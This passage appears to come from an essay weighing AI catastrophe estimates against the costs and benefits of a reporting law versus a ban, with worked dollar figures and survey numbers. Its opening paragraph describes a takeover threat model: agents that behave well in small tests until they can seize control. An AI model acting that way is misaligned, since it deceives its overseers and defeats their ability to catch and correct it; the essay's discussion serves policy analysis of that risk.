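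Bengio and Russell co-wrote Cohen and colleagues' article on agents that behave well until they have the means to take control. Such an agent would do well in the small jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to expose a bad system. The dispute is largely about whether dangerous systems fail early and visibly. If they do, lawmakers can learn from accidents, and resilience is a sensible policy. Otherwise, the first clear failure could be the catastrophe, and only limits on building such systems would come in time.

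### How the probability affects the choice of law

Whether a law is worthwhile depends on the chance of a catastrophe, the damage it would do, how much of the risk the law removes, and what the law costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. A reporting law that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A ban that costs $2 trillion in lost benefits and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above 8%. The reporting law would therefore be worthwhile at both the superforecasters' 2.1% and AI Impacts' median of 10%, but the ban would be worthwhile only at 10%.

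Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about the ban if they value human survival differently. For someone who counts extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion, the ban is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.4%, which is almost exactly the superforecasters' estimate.

Surveys can help estimate the first of the three quantities, but they provide almost no evidence on how much risk a law would remove. If developers evaded the ban so easily that it removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe were above 80%. If the ban handed the lead to a less careful developer abroad, it would increase the danger, and no probability of catastrophe could justify it. Neither the 68% of voters who support the Sanders and Casar bill nor the researchers who fear extinction were estimating how much risk a ban would remove.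 For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers still disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.
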